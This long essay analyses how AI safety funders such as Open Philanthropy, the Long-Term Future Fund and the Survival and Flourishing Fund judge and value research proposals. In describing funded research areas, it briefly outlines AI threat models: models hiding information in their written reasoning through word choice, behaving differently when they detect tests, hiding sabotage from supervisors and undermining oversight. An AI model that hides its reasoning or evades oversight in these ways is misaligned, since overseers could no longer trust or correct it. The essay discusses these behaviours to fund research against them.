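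Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a particularly detailed call. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas in technical AI safety. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff then invited the promising ones to submit a full proposal.

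Three hundred words is too few for an applicant to explain how a project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy did not require that explanation at that stage. It had done much of the reasoning itself when it chose the areas, and it described the two threat models behind them. In the first, AI agents about as capable as people accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the second, AI becomes far more capable than people, and the methods that controlled earlier systems stop working, perhaps because the AI can tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave. Staff might later ask applicants to connect their project to these scenarios, but applicants mainly had to show that it belonged to an area and met that area's conditions.

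This division of labour is sensible because someone who is good at experiments on language models may have no useful opinion about human extinction, and under this system they don't need one. But if Open Philanthropy is wrong about an area, everyone it funds there shares the mistake. In the call, Open Philanthropy acknowledges one likely source of error, which is that its list is biased towards areas its grant evaluators already know.

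Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it was especially keen to fund and put a dagger on three where proposals would face a higher bar. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally pick a starred one. It gave its reasons in a separate guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), short for "technical AI safety request for proposals".

One starred area is encoded reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice a bad plan. But a model could hide information in its choice of words, for example by starting with "Sure" or "Alright" depending on the result of an intermediate calculation. Written reasoning can mislead in other ways, but Open Philanthropy limited the area to this one because it considered it more neglected, riskier and easier to mitigate than the others. These are the three factors used to score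 research areas, applied to a much narrower problem and without numbers.

Open Philanthropy also starred research on estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model does something terrible in response to one request in a million. Testers would need about three million random requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a billion requests from users would produce it about a thousand times. Researchers use knowledge of a model's internal workings to estimate such probabilities without having to observe the misbehaviour. Open Philanthropy prefers that they also test their methods on behaviour common enough to count directly, so they can check their estimates.

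The third example is the practical use of "white-box" techniques, which need access to a model's internals. Open Philanthropy starred this area even though such techniques had rarely beaten methods that treat the model as a closed box. It wanted researchers to try them on useful tasks, partly to learn which ones work, and it required a comparison with the strongest closed-box alternative. The guide cites an attempt to reduce bias by adjusting a model's internal features that did no better than a good prompt. A paper that only identified an interesting feature would not meet this condition.

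Some of the conditions also deal with counterfactual impact. In the area on jailbreaks and accidental misalignment, applicants had to look for cases where a model competently pursues a goal its developers tried to rule out. Mere mistakes did not qualify, because Open Philanthropy expects them to become rarer as developers make their models more capable. Ren and colleagues used much the same argument against benchmarks whose scores improve with scale, but a reviewer can apply this eligibility condition to a single project without calculating a correlation.

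### What a dagger means

The three areas marked with daggers were more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots", or entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. According to the guide, the first two have historically had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to" their tractability. Moonshots had failed to make clear progress, especially towards systems that use computing power efficiently enough to compete with existing ones. Open Philanthropy added that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones in all three areas.

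A dagger therefore combines a judgment about the research with a judgment about the people evaluating it. A funder with different experts should use only the judgment about the research, but the guide doesn't indicate how much each contributed. A dagger also doesn't mean that an area is unimportant. Open Philanthropy says it is far from certain that existing approaches will be enough for superintelligent AI, and it offered to consider planning grants of three or six months for people with an idea for a moonshot.

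Applicants with a moonshot also had to explain why their research would meaningfully reduce risk if it succeeded, which is close to the first question on the x-risk sheet. In most other areas, the published conditions concern the experiment. Asking for more explanation of new ideas is reasonable, but it means someone working in a popular area may never have to defend its relevance.

The guide has no general equivalent of the sheet's red-teaming question. Under white-box techniques, it invites research on how to get the best possible performance from a model during safety tests, and notes that a strong version of this work could be used to make models more capable after training. Hendrycks and Mazeika's boxes would flag such a project. There is still a good argument for funding it, because a company that underestimates its model may release something dangerous. But the published conditions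 don't require applicants to make that argument or estimate the effect on capabilities.

### Criteria for benchmarks and for governance

Open Philanthropy was more explicit about catastrophe when it asked for new tests of what AI agents can do. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, which closed to new applications in April 2025, lists five criteria that every new benchmark had to meet:

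- **Relevance to global catastrophic risk:** the tasks measure an ability that matters in a plausible threat model.
- **Agentic capabilities:** the AI has to break down a complex task and pursue it over many steps without help.
- **Construct validity:** high scores go with high performance in the real world, and low scores with poor performance.
- **Difficulty:** the tasks challenge world-class experts and probably take them days or longer.
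- **Good scientific practice:** for example, researchers keep some test questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

The first criterion has a high threshold. Open Philanthropy defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause enormous harm, such as threatening billions of lives, whereas the 2025 expert survey covered harms of more than 100 deaths. The call lists four kinds of qualifying ability: AI research, mastering unfamiliar adversarial environments, undermining human oversight, and cyberattacks. Applicants could propose another if they had a specific threat model showing that a catastrophe would require it. This is a stricter test than asking for a scenario in which the work would be useful, because a reviewer can try to refute a claim of necessity by describing a catastrophe that doesn't require the ability.

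Difficulty is the criterion that a benchmark is most likely to stop meeting. The call gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models scored under 2% on it when it came out, 25% by early 2025, and 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts for the last figure. A benchmark could meet all five criteria when a funder approved it and no longer be difficult enough by the time the paper came out.

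Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance is much less specific, understandably, since it covered law, international relations and company policy as well as technical work. Staff assessed applications "holistically" and listed six main considerations. In the first round, they gave the most weight to whether the project had a plausible theory of change for reducing catastrophic risk, whether the applicants had a good track record, and whether they showed strategic judgment. Staff then also considered the project's risks, its cost-effectiveness and the size of the grant.

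The call describes "cost-effectiveness" as a reasonable, well-justified budget that takes into account demands on other people, such as evaluators' time, rather than as an estimate of how much risk each dollar removes. The criterion on project risks is better than its counterpart on the x-risk sheet because applicants have to identify the most serious dangers and show that they can prioritise among them, not list everything that could go wrong. Padding the answer therefore counts against them.

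For research projects, Coefficient Giving also suggests asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A study fails this test if everyone would do the same thing whatever it found. The test would work equally well for many machine-learning papers, and it doesn't require estimating the probability of extinction.

The governance call set a different threshold, excluding work without major relevance to catastrophic risks from "transformative AI". Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines transformative AI as software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That definition is about the size of the change, good or bad, so an applicant still had to explain how the change could become a catastrophe.

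### One proposal under six sets of criteria

The Long-Term Future Fund makes relatively small grants, often to individuals. One of its fund managers considers each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is high enough. The threshold used to be between 2.0 and 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 by the time the fund described the process in 2023.

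AI companies also fund outside research. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The research must concern the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One suggested project is to improve a model's defensive skills, such as detecting cyberattacks, while improving its offensive skills as little as possible. This resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's balance between safety and capabilities, but here capability gains are welcome if they help defenders more than attackers. Thinking Machines also releases open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in making them safer, though the research could be useful to everyone.

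Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call with an October 2026 deadline, is based on a different concern, that computing power, talent and decisions about AI are becoming too centralised. It offers money, computing power and office space, and prioritises projects that rely heavily on AI and whose members want to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

Suppose two recent graduates in Toronto ask for $150,000 to spend a year building the imaginary deception detector. They would train it on the internals of an open-weight model and compare it with a second model that reads only the open-weight model's answers. The table shows how they would probably fare, ignoring that the calls were open at different times.

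| Call | Likely verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Eligible, and possibly in a favoured area | It includes a comparison with a strong alternative |
| Open Philanthropy, new benchmarks | Ineligible | It monitors a model instead of measuring what an agent can do |
| Coefficient Giving, governance | Redirected to the technical call | It is a technical project, and too small |
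| Long-Term Future Fund | Uncertain | It depends on the managers' scores and the current threshold |
| Thinking Machines | Eligible for credits only | It uses an open-weight model, but most of the budget is salaries |
| Foresight Institute | Low priority | The team is not planning to join a hub |

The detector does well in the technical call because Open Philanthropy specifically wanted a reliable lie detector for language models, which could reveal many other kinds of bad behaviour. The graduates would have to choose a research area for the project, and the obvious one, "activation monitoring", is not starred. But they could submit the same experiments under the starred area of white-box techniques, which also includes designing better detectors of this kind. This would follow the call's recommendation to choose a starred area.

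The applicants could also redesign the project to qualify as a benchmark, by testing whether an AI agent can hide sabotage from its supervisors during several days of realistic work instead of building a detector. That is different research, and Open Philanthropy presumably wanted its criteria to cause this change. For the governance call, they could study whether regulators should require companies to use such detectors, but they would probably need a larger budget and an experienced adviser.

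Most of these verdicts depend on whether the detector matches what the funder is looking for, and some depend on where the team lives or how much money it needs. Few depend on how much the detector would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a project is irrelevant to existential risk, especially if the researchers applied to only one funder.

The Long-Term Future Fund's verdict is the hardest to predict, but the fund has published *The grant decision boundary*, which lists fictionalised versions of grants it narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. The first is a six-month stipend for independent safety research that includes detecting deception, so a project like the graduates' could well be borderline. The fund changed the details to protect applicants, so outsiders can't check whether they would have reached the same verdict.

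### What is known about the results

Funders mostly keep rejections private. Coefficient Giving warned governance applicants that it would not usually give feedback on expressions of interest, because it expected too many of them. But in June 2025, the head of a Washington advocacy group that closed after running out of money published rejection emails from several funders. Open Philanthropy's email was the most informative, and the others contained almost no reasons. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and said its counterfactual impact did not meet an especially high bar for lobbying organisations. The group's head pointed out that Open Philanthropy's email did not mention strategic judgment, project risks or scale, three of the six considerations in its own call.

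The head of a group that has lost its funding is not a neutral critic, and a short email may leave out much of what the staff discussed. The group also lobbied, which funders may judge differently from research. Still, the emails show how little an applicant can learn from a rejection, since the group could not tell whether it had come close to being funded or never had a chance.

Open Philanthropy reports that government institutes in the UK and US tested leading models before release using LAB-Bench and Cybench, two benchmarks funded through its 2023 call. Such use is one of the steps between a paper and a lower risk, but it doesn't show that the tests changed any company's decision, or that nobody would have built similar benchmarks without the call. LAB-Bench was also becoming too easy. The 2025 call cites a result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat people in two of five categories.

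Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, says that funders like Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting influential organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. That may be true, but it is an insider's assessment. A fairer test would compare what narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants did over the next few years. The Long-Term Future Fund's numerical scores would make such a study fairly easy, but no funder seems to have published one.

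It is also unclear how often applicants reword work they had already planned. The technical call made this easy because it accepted any number of 300-word expressions of interest and allowed research on other kinds of AI if the insights could plausibly transfer to language models. Since authors at ICLR often just reworded criticised papers, some grant applicants probably did the same. A funder could check by comparing applications with what the same researchers had published or posted before the call. Some rewording would be harmless, because a good project may deserve funding even if the applicant first described it differently.

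### When a few people choose for a whole field

Large funders' threat models matter more if researchers have nowhere else to apply. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, and that they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving offered to share governance applications with more than 20 other philanthropists, which saves applicants time but means that many donors may rely on the same staff's opinion.

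Researchers who, like Critch, worry most about interactions between obedient AI systems would find few topics in the technical call that obviously fit their work. Both of Open Philanthropy's threat models involve AI that fails to do what people want. The research areas include secret communication between models, but none is mainly about competition between obedient systems. Open Philanthropy did not exclude such research, since it would consider other topics and had a separate call for governance. But the technical call made this research less attractive to someone who needed a grant and could work on either obedient systems or disobedient ones.

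The advocacy group's head suspected a similar effect in AI policy, after counting about three researchers for every advocate in the field and about four for every advocate among grantmakers. The head thought grantmakers with a research background feel more comfortable funding research, which fits Open Philanthropy's admission that its list favours familiar areas. But the field and its grantmakers may both have recruited from the same community, where researchers are more common, so the ratios alone can't show that one group's makeup caused the other's.

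### Discretion or a scoring formula

Funders could reduce this influence, or at least make it visible, by publishing a formula that assigns points to each criterion. The advocacy group's head had used one for years to judge grants for homelessness services. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the final scores.

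Grantmakers in AI safety have given several reasons for not publishing explicit criteria. One said that applicants would exploit explicit targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once favoured estimating how much risk each grant would remove per dollar, but came to think that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment. Another said the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles, so it had no universal criteria to publish. Part-time grantmakers also have little time to write detailed explanations.

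The answer to the first objection was that good criteria are hard to fake. When inspectors check whether a restaurant's floor is clean, the easiest way to pass is usually to clean it. Similarly, Open Philanthropy requires researchers to compare a white-box method with the best alternative, and the easiest way to report a fair comparison is to run one. A theory of change is more like a restaurant's written promise to be clean, because anyone can write a plausible one. Awarding it five points out of ten would not make it more informative.

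The difficulty of estimating benefits is a stronger reason for discretion. Apartments can be counted, but nobody can measure how much a paper on deception reduced the risk of extinction, and adding up uncertain scores could make the total look more precise than it is. This justifies letting grantmakers overrule a score, but not keeping their reasons private. The advocacy group's head also recommended letting them overrule scores, as long as they explain why. A funder worried about gaming could publish its criteria in advance, keep the weights private while the call is open, and release anonymised scores and reasons afterwards. Applicants and other donors could then learn from differences between managers, because they could see which principles had led to which grants.

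### From judging proposals to looking for founders

In 2026, Coefficient Giving moved away from waiting for good applications. It closed the governance call in January so that staff could spend more time finding and filling critical gaps. Hazell describes this as a normal part of the job, which includes recruiting people to found new organisations. In September, its *Project Tailwind* invited founders to take on important AI safety problems that "no one owns". That phrase describes neglectedness, a criterion the funder now applies before there is an applicant. This may be the best way to get work on problems that researchers have overlooked. It also gives the funder's threat model more influence, since staff choose the problem as well as the people.

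Funders may soon have far more money to spend. In March, Hazell expected AI safety grants to pass $1 billion a year soon and perhaps reach several billion. At $1 billion, even 60 people sharing the work equally would each be responsible for about $17 million a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives a much larger estimate of $40 billion a year, which depends on two AI companies going public. One of them, Anthropic, had done so by late November, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

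With that much money, funders could accept many proposals that they would have rejected in 2025, without changing their minds about any of them. They could also end up with less money and reject proposals they would have accepted. Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several major donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Such donors may also be uncomfortable funding research that would make AI companies less profitable. These calls contain no evidence that such discomfort has affected a decision, but funders could make this easier to check by publishing their reasons for rejecting proposals.

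## Estimating the value of research in numbers

Even grantmakers who distrust numerical estimates have to decide whether to fund one excellent project or ten good ones for the same money. A ranking isn't enough to make this decision, because it doesn't show how much better one project is than another. Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, ran two experiments in which judges had to quantify that difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses numbers from judges to allocate tens of millions of dollars.

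### Fifteen documents in pairs

In the first experiment, described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to compare 15 documents. The documents ranged from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's paper founding information theory. Each researcher used an app that showed two documents at a time, and entered how many times more valuable one was than the other. The app chose the pairs with a sorting algorithm, so nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

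To put the answers on one scale, Sempere gave a paper about Goodhart's law the value 1 and multiplied along each chain of comparisons leading to it. Suppose a judge directly values a document at 25 times the reference paper, while chains through other documents give 20 and 60. The document's value is the geometric mean:

(25 × 20 × 60)^(1/3) ≈ 31

The judges ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, which was not difficult because the list included documents as different as a work by Shannon and a forum comment. They disagreed much more about how many times more valuable one document was than another. One judge valued the best document at about 126,000 times the worst, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Another judge's range was 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of about four trillion.

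Judges also contradicted themselves. One rated document M at twice L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J, which implies that M is worth 400 times J. When the same judge compared M and J directly, he put M at only 33 times J. In another case, two chains of comparisons between the same pair of documents gave ratios of 10 and 50,000. The judge with the range of 12.6 was generally consistent because he paid particular attention to consistency, so a consistent judge can still disagree with the others.

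Sempere had hoped that the combined values would be close to a "ground truth" on which to build a system for funding research, but became more sceptical after seeing them. However, the judges spent only an hour or two on the task, and some were unsure what "value" meant.

A statistical model can help with the contradictions, and Moss (2022) proposed one in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*. In a simple model of this kind, each stated ratio is the true ratio multiplied by a random error, and linear regression on the logarithms finds the values that fit best. For M and J, the geometric mean of the two routes is √(400 × 33), or about 115. Regression gives about 62, because the 400 is the product of three uncertain guesses and so gets less weight than the 33, which is a single guess. Both methods produce a consistent scale, but their results differ by almost a factor of two, and the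 judge's answers alone aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

### Nine grants, estimated twice

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) gave judges clearer instructions and a chance to talk. Six people, at least four of whom had taken part before, estimated the relative values of nine grants, using what they knew about the results four years later. They had to estimate the counterfactual value of each grant, not the value of the project it paid for.

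The judges first used the app, which now accepted ranges. An answer of "1 to 10" meant that they were 90% sure the ratio was between those numbers. They then compared the grants in each category with one reference grant, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.

Five judges used both methods. In 19 of 45 cases, a judge's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, and Sempere found this very surprising. If 90% ranges are accurate, two of them will both contain the true value at least 80% of the time, so on average at most nine of the 45 pairs should fail to overlap. The judges were probably far too confident. Some may also have misunderstood the task, since the instructions didn't make clear whether to estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value.

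After seeing both sets of results, the judges gave their best guesses. One assigned 71% of the total value to a single grant, for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour, and then each judge divided roughly 100 units of value among them.

Sempere found the final estimates mostly in agreement because the judges' ranges overlapped, but overlap is a lenient test. For one grant, a judge gave a range of 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anything. Two others gave −16 to 54 and 48 to 90, which overlap only between 48 and 54. The discussion's effect on the estimates is also hard to determine, because the judges used a different method afterwards, and Sempere's summaries show means before the discussion and medians after.

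Even if the estimates really did converge, the cause could be social pressure as well as shared knowledge. Sempere considers convergence a weak sign of accuracy and suggests asking a separate group to make its own estimates, which would be a much better check. This would be feasible, since the whole experiment took an estimated 20 to 40 hours.

### Estimating each step instead

For more important decisions, Sempere prefers to estimate each step by which a project might reduce risk. The Oxford grant went to the group known as GovAI. In Sempere's example, there is a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that the developer is then DeepMind. GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. The reduction in existential risk is

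0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points

Sempere's figure is half this, 0.081, apparently because the calculation also multiplies by the initial 50%, which the five-point increase already takes into account. Sempere then replaces the single numbers with ranges and reports 0.52 percentage points, about six times the first estimate. The average recalculated from the published ranges is about 0.05, so the reported figure seems to be ten times too high. With both errors corrected, using ranges lowers the estimate by about two thirds, from about 0.16 to 0.05.

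Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds after these corrections. Sempere cites an estimate that donors should pay at least $100 million to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, so even 0.05 points would be worth $500 million, far more than the grant of about $430,000. But the conclusion depends heavily on the five-point improvement, which Sempere based mostly on GovAI's Allan Dafoe taking a senior job at DeepMind. Sempere calls this approach very crude and thinks a better estimate could be less than a tenth as large.

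One advantage of this method is that readers can find and correct such slips in a published calculation, which they can't do when a judge simply says that a grant deserves 71 units out of 100.

### Tables of ratios

Ozzie Gooen, a judge in both experiments, later proposed *Relative value functions* as a way to store estimates. The estimates form a table that gives the value of each item relative to every other, as a ratio with a range. Suppose a funder thinks that two similar papers on jailbreaks could each be worth anywhere from 0.01 to 1 on some common scale, but is confident that the second is 1.5 to 2 times as valuable as the first. The table records that ratio directly, while someone who knew only the two separate ranges would conclude that the second paper could be worth anything from a hundredth of the first to a hundred times as much.

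In the discussion of Gooen's proposal, one reader worried that people would enter contradictory ratios, such as valuing an apple and a banana at five cherries each but an apple at two bananas. Gooen correctly replied that a computer program can easily keep a table consistent. Someone still has to choose the ratios, though, and Gooen's method is meant to represent judgments rather than improve them.

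*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* used 50 responses from people with experience in AI alignment. Its unit of value was one extra technical alignment researcher from a training programme such as MATS. The median respondent's answers implied that this was worth as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, while improving American AI policy by five percentage points was worth about $8.1 million. One reader found the policy figure implausibly low. Another thought "5%" was so poorly defined that almost any clarification would wildly change the answers, and taking a median doesn't correct for respondents interpreting the question differently.

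### How the S-process allocates money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the money. The "S" in S-process stands for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the process lets the funder and a group of evaluators, called recommenders, simulate many ways of delegating the decisions. It works roughly as follows:

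1. Recommenders read the applications and investigate the promising ones.
2. For each application, a recommender draws a curve of marginal value, which shows how useful each further dollar would be. In earlier rounds, the recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would become useless, and how the curve bends in between.
3. Recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, and can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.
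4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much to rely on each of them.
5. A program allocates the money in small steps, typically $1,000. At each step it finds the recommender the funder values most at that point, then gives the money to the project that this recommender values most, taking into account what the project has already received from anyone.
6. The funder examines the result and can adjust it before committing any money.

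Suppose a funder has $60,000 for two projects, the imaginary deception detector and a theorem about when AI agents deceive people. Ana prefers the detector, while Ben doubts that results from experiments on current models will apply to later ones. The table shows how much Ana and Ben value each successive $10,000.

| $10,000 received by the project | Ana: detector | Ana: theorem | Ben: detector | Ben: theorem |
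|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 | 35 | 90 |
| Second | 8 | 5 | 25 | 70 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 15 | 50 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 5 | 30 |

The funder trusts Ana more and lets her direct two steps for each of Ben's. To keep the example short, we fix that ratio and set each step at $10,000.

| Step | Recommender | Value of next $10,000 for detector | Value of next $10,000 for theorem | Money goes to |
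|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 10 | 7 | Detector |
| 2 | Ana | 8 | 7 | Detector |
| 3 | Ben | 15 | 90 | Theorem |
| 4 | Ana | 6 | 5 | Detector |
| 5 | Ana | 4 | 5 | Theorem |
| 6 | Ben | 5 | 50 | Theorem |

Each project gets $30,000. If Ana had directed all the money, she would have given $40,000 to the detector and $20,000 to the theorem, and Ben would have done the reverse.

Ana and Ben don't need to share a threat model, a definition of importance or a scale. Ben's numbers are larger than Ana's, but this gives him no extra influence because the program compares them only with his other numbers. If Ana persuades him that the detector would work on later models, he can redraw his curve. The funder gets an allocation even if they still disagree.

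### Honest and dishonest curves

Ana could lie to get the allocation she would have chosen alone, which is $40,000 for the detector and $20,000 for the theorem. If she claimed that the theorem was worthless, the money in step 5 would go to the detector, and Ben would still fund the theorem in steps 3 and 6.

Oliver Habryka, who built the S-process, discussed this kind of gaming with Chen in a 2026 conversation, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. He said that the funder decides last, so they can check each recommender's reasoning and give less money, or none, if someone seems to be gaming the system. This safeguard works only if the funder has enough time and knowledge to notice the gaming.

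Applicants can also affect the curves. If the curve is a straight line that reaches zero at $200,000, a dollar added after the first $150,000 is worth 25% as much as the first dollar. If the applicant convinces the recommender that funding would be useful up to $400,000, that same dollar is worth 62.5% as much as the first. An applicant who needs $200,000 therefore has a reason to describe what it would do with twice as much.

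Recommenders may not believe their own numbers either. In an earlier round, none of them entered values that differed by orders of magnitude, though one thought that honest estimates should have differed that much. In Sempere's first experiment, the judges' values differed by five to thirteen orders of magnitude. The S-process can still produce reasonable grants if recommenders rank the applications sensibly, but its curves would then be poor estimates of how much good the money does.

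### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three tracks. Six were in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track, which focused on concentrations of power, and three in the Fairness Track, which focused on using AI to help disadvantaged people. A simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender" used the average of everyone's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. The round's recommendations totaled $34.33 million, well above the expected $10 million to $20 million.

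| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |

The Main Track's recommenders may have valued the Machine Intelligence Research Institute highly but directed less money to it because the Freedom Track had already funded it. Similarly, Ana would have given the theorem $20,000 if she had been deciding alone, but she directed only $10,000 to it because Ben funded the rest. Readers need the curves to tell whether a low amount reflects disagreement about value or funding from someone else. Recommenders can publish their curves, but the announcement gives only the resulting amounts. These are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, which is still far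 more precise than anyone's knowledge of what the research is worth.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that its process favours projects at least one recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. One company, Ovelle Bio, received a recommendation for $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed the decision. This approach is useful if unusual ideas are often the best ones, but it could also support a project whose harms only its critics have noticed. The mean recommender gives some weight to broader support, but directed only about a tenth of the money.

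The 2025 round also introduced matching pledges, which pay out only if an organisation raises money from other donors. Applicants who accepted them got a boost in the simulation, so an organisation's total partly reflects its willingness to raise money elsewhere.

The curves remain useful after a round ends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports simulations of larger budgets. METR would receive another $220,000 if the budget grew by $5 million, and another $1.21 million if it grew by $15 million. Other donors can use these figures without repeating the evaluation, although the larger scenario partly extrapolates from Tallinn's curves for the recommenders.

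For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million. The simulation doesn't compare climate projects with AI safety projects, so the organisers decide how to divide money between those causes when they set the budgets. To be guaranteed consideration in any round, applicants must first receive a "speculation grant", a faster grant approved by one of the fund's trusted advisers.

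Habryka told Chen that the fund had blocked these early grants to advocacy organisations in 2026, and guessed that this had delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He also called it "insane" to expect every recommender to read every application, though the fund's published rules require them only to skim those that have received a speculation grant. He was planning a rival platform with quarterly rounds, where more donors could see a simulated result before deciding how much to give. Even without a shared rubric, the people who run the S-process influence the results by deciding who can apply and who evaluates the applications.

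### Opinions checked against opinions

*How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024) distinguishes research that is good because it works from research that is good in the opinion of good researchers, and argues that only the second test is available for aligning superintelligent AI. Sempere's experiments and the S-process both rely on opinion. Sempere's judges knew what had happened in the four years after each grant, but not how much the grant had changed the risk of a catastrophe. Habryka says the S-process evaluates speculation grants retroactively, but this still compares one person's judgment with other people's.

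Recommenders could make checkable predictions, such as whether a major AI company will use the deception detector within three years. A funder could then rely more on recommenders whose predictions came true. Recommenders might still be wrong about the detector's value, but the funder would know whether they can predict which research people will use.

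## How far expert judges agree

Funders who rely on expert opinion might support different projects if they asked different experts. Machine-learning conferences have measured how much the choice of reviewers matters by sending the same papers to two groups. The reviewers judged scientific quality, which is probably easier to agree on than whether a paper reduces existential risk.

### Two committees for the same papers

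Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two committees, and had both review each one independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version from 2021, in which the committees did not know that a second copy of the paper existed. The kappas in the last row are calculated from the counts.

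| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. They actually disagreed only about a third less often than that. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those papers raises the disagreement rate to 26.6% and lowers kappa to 0.31.

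In 2021, committees agreed on 49% of acceptances and 85% of rejections. Committees that rejected papers at random at the same rate would have agreed on 77% of rejections, so the 85% is only 8 percentage points above chance.

Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

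Agreement was worse on the papers the committees rated highest. One committee recommended 29 papers for oral presentations or "spotlights" and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This should worry funders who can support only a few of their applicants.

The result closest to existential relevance is about ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. They agreed on about 96% of all the papers, but nearly all of that agreement was on papers neither flagged, and kappa was only about 0.11.

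According to Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, these are still the only two experiments that directly measure how often committees disagree. Huang used public reviews of 36,113 papers to estimate that the rate at ICLR was 20–25% between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The estimate comes from a statistical model and may be too low. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the observed rate was 26.6%.

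*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help from them. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were almost identical. We can infer little about consistency from these results, because two groups can accept the same share of papers while choosing different ones. The policies also differed less in practice than in their rules, since 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted in a later survey to using a language model.

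### Quality, influence and significance

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

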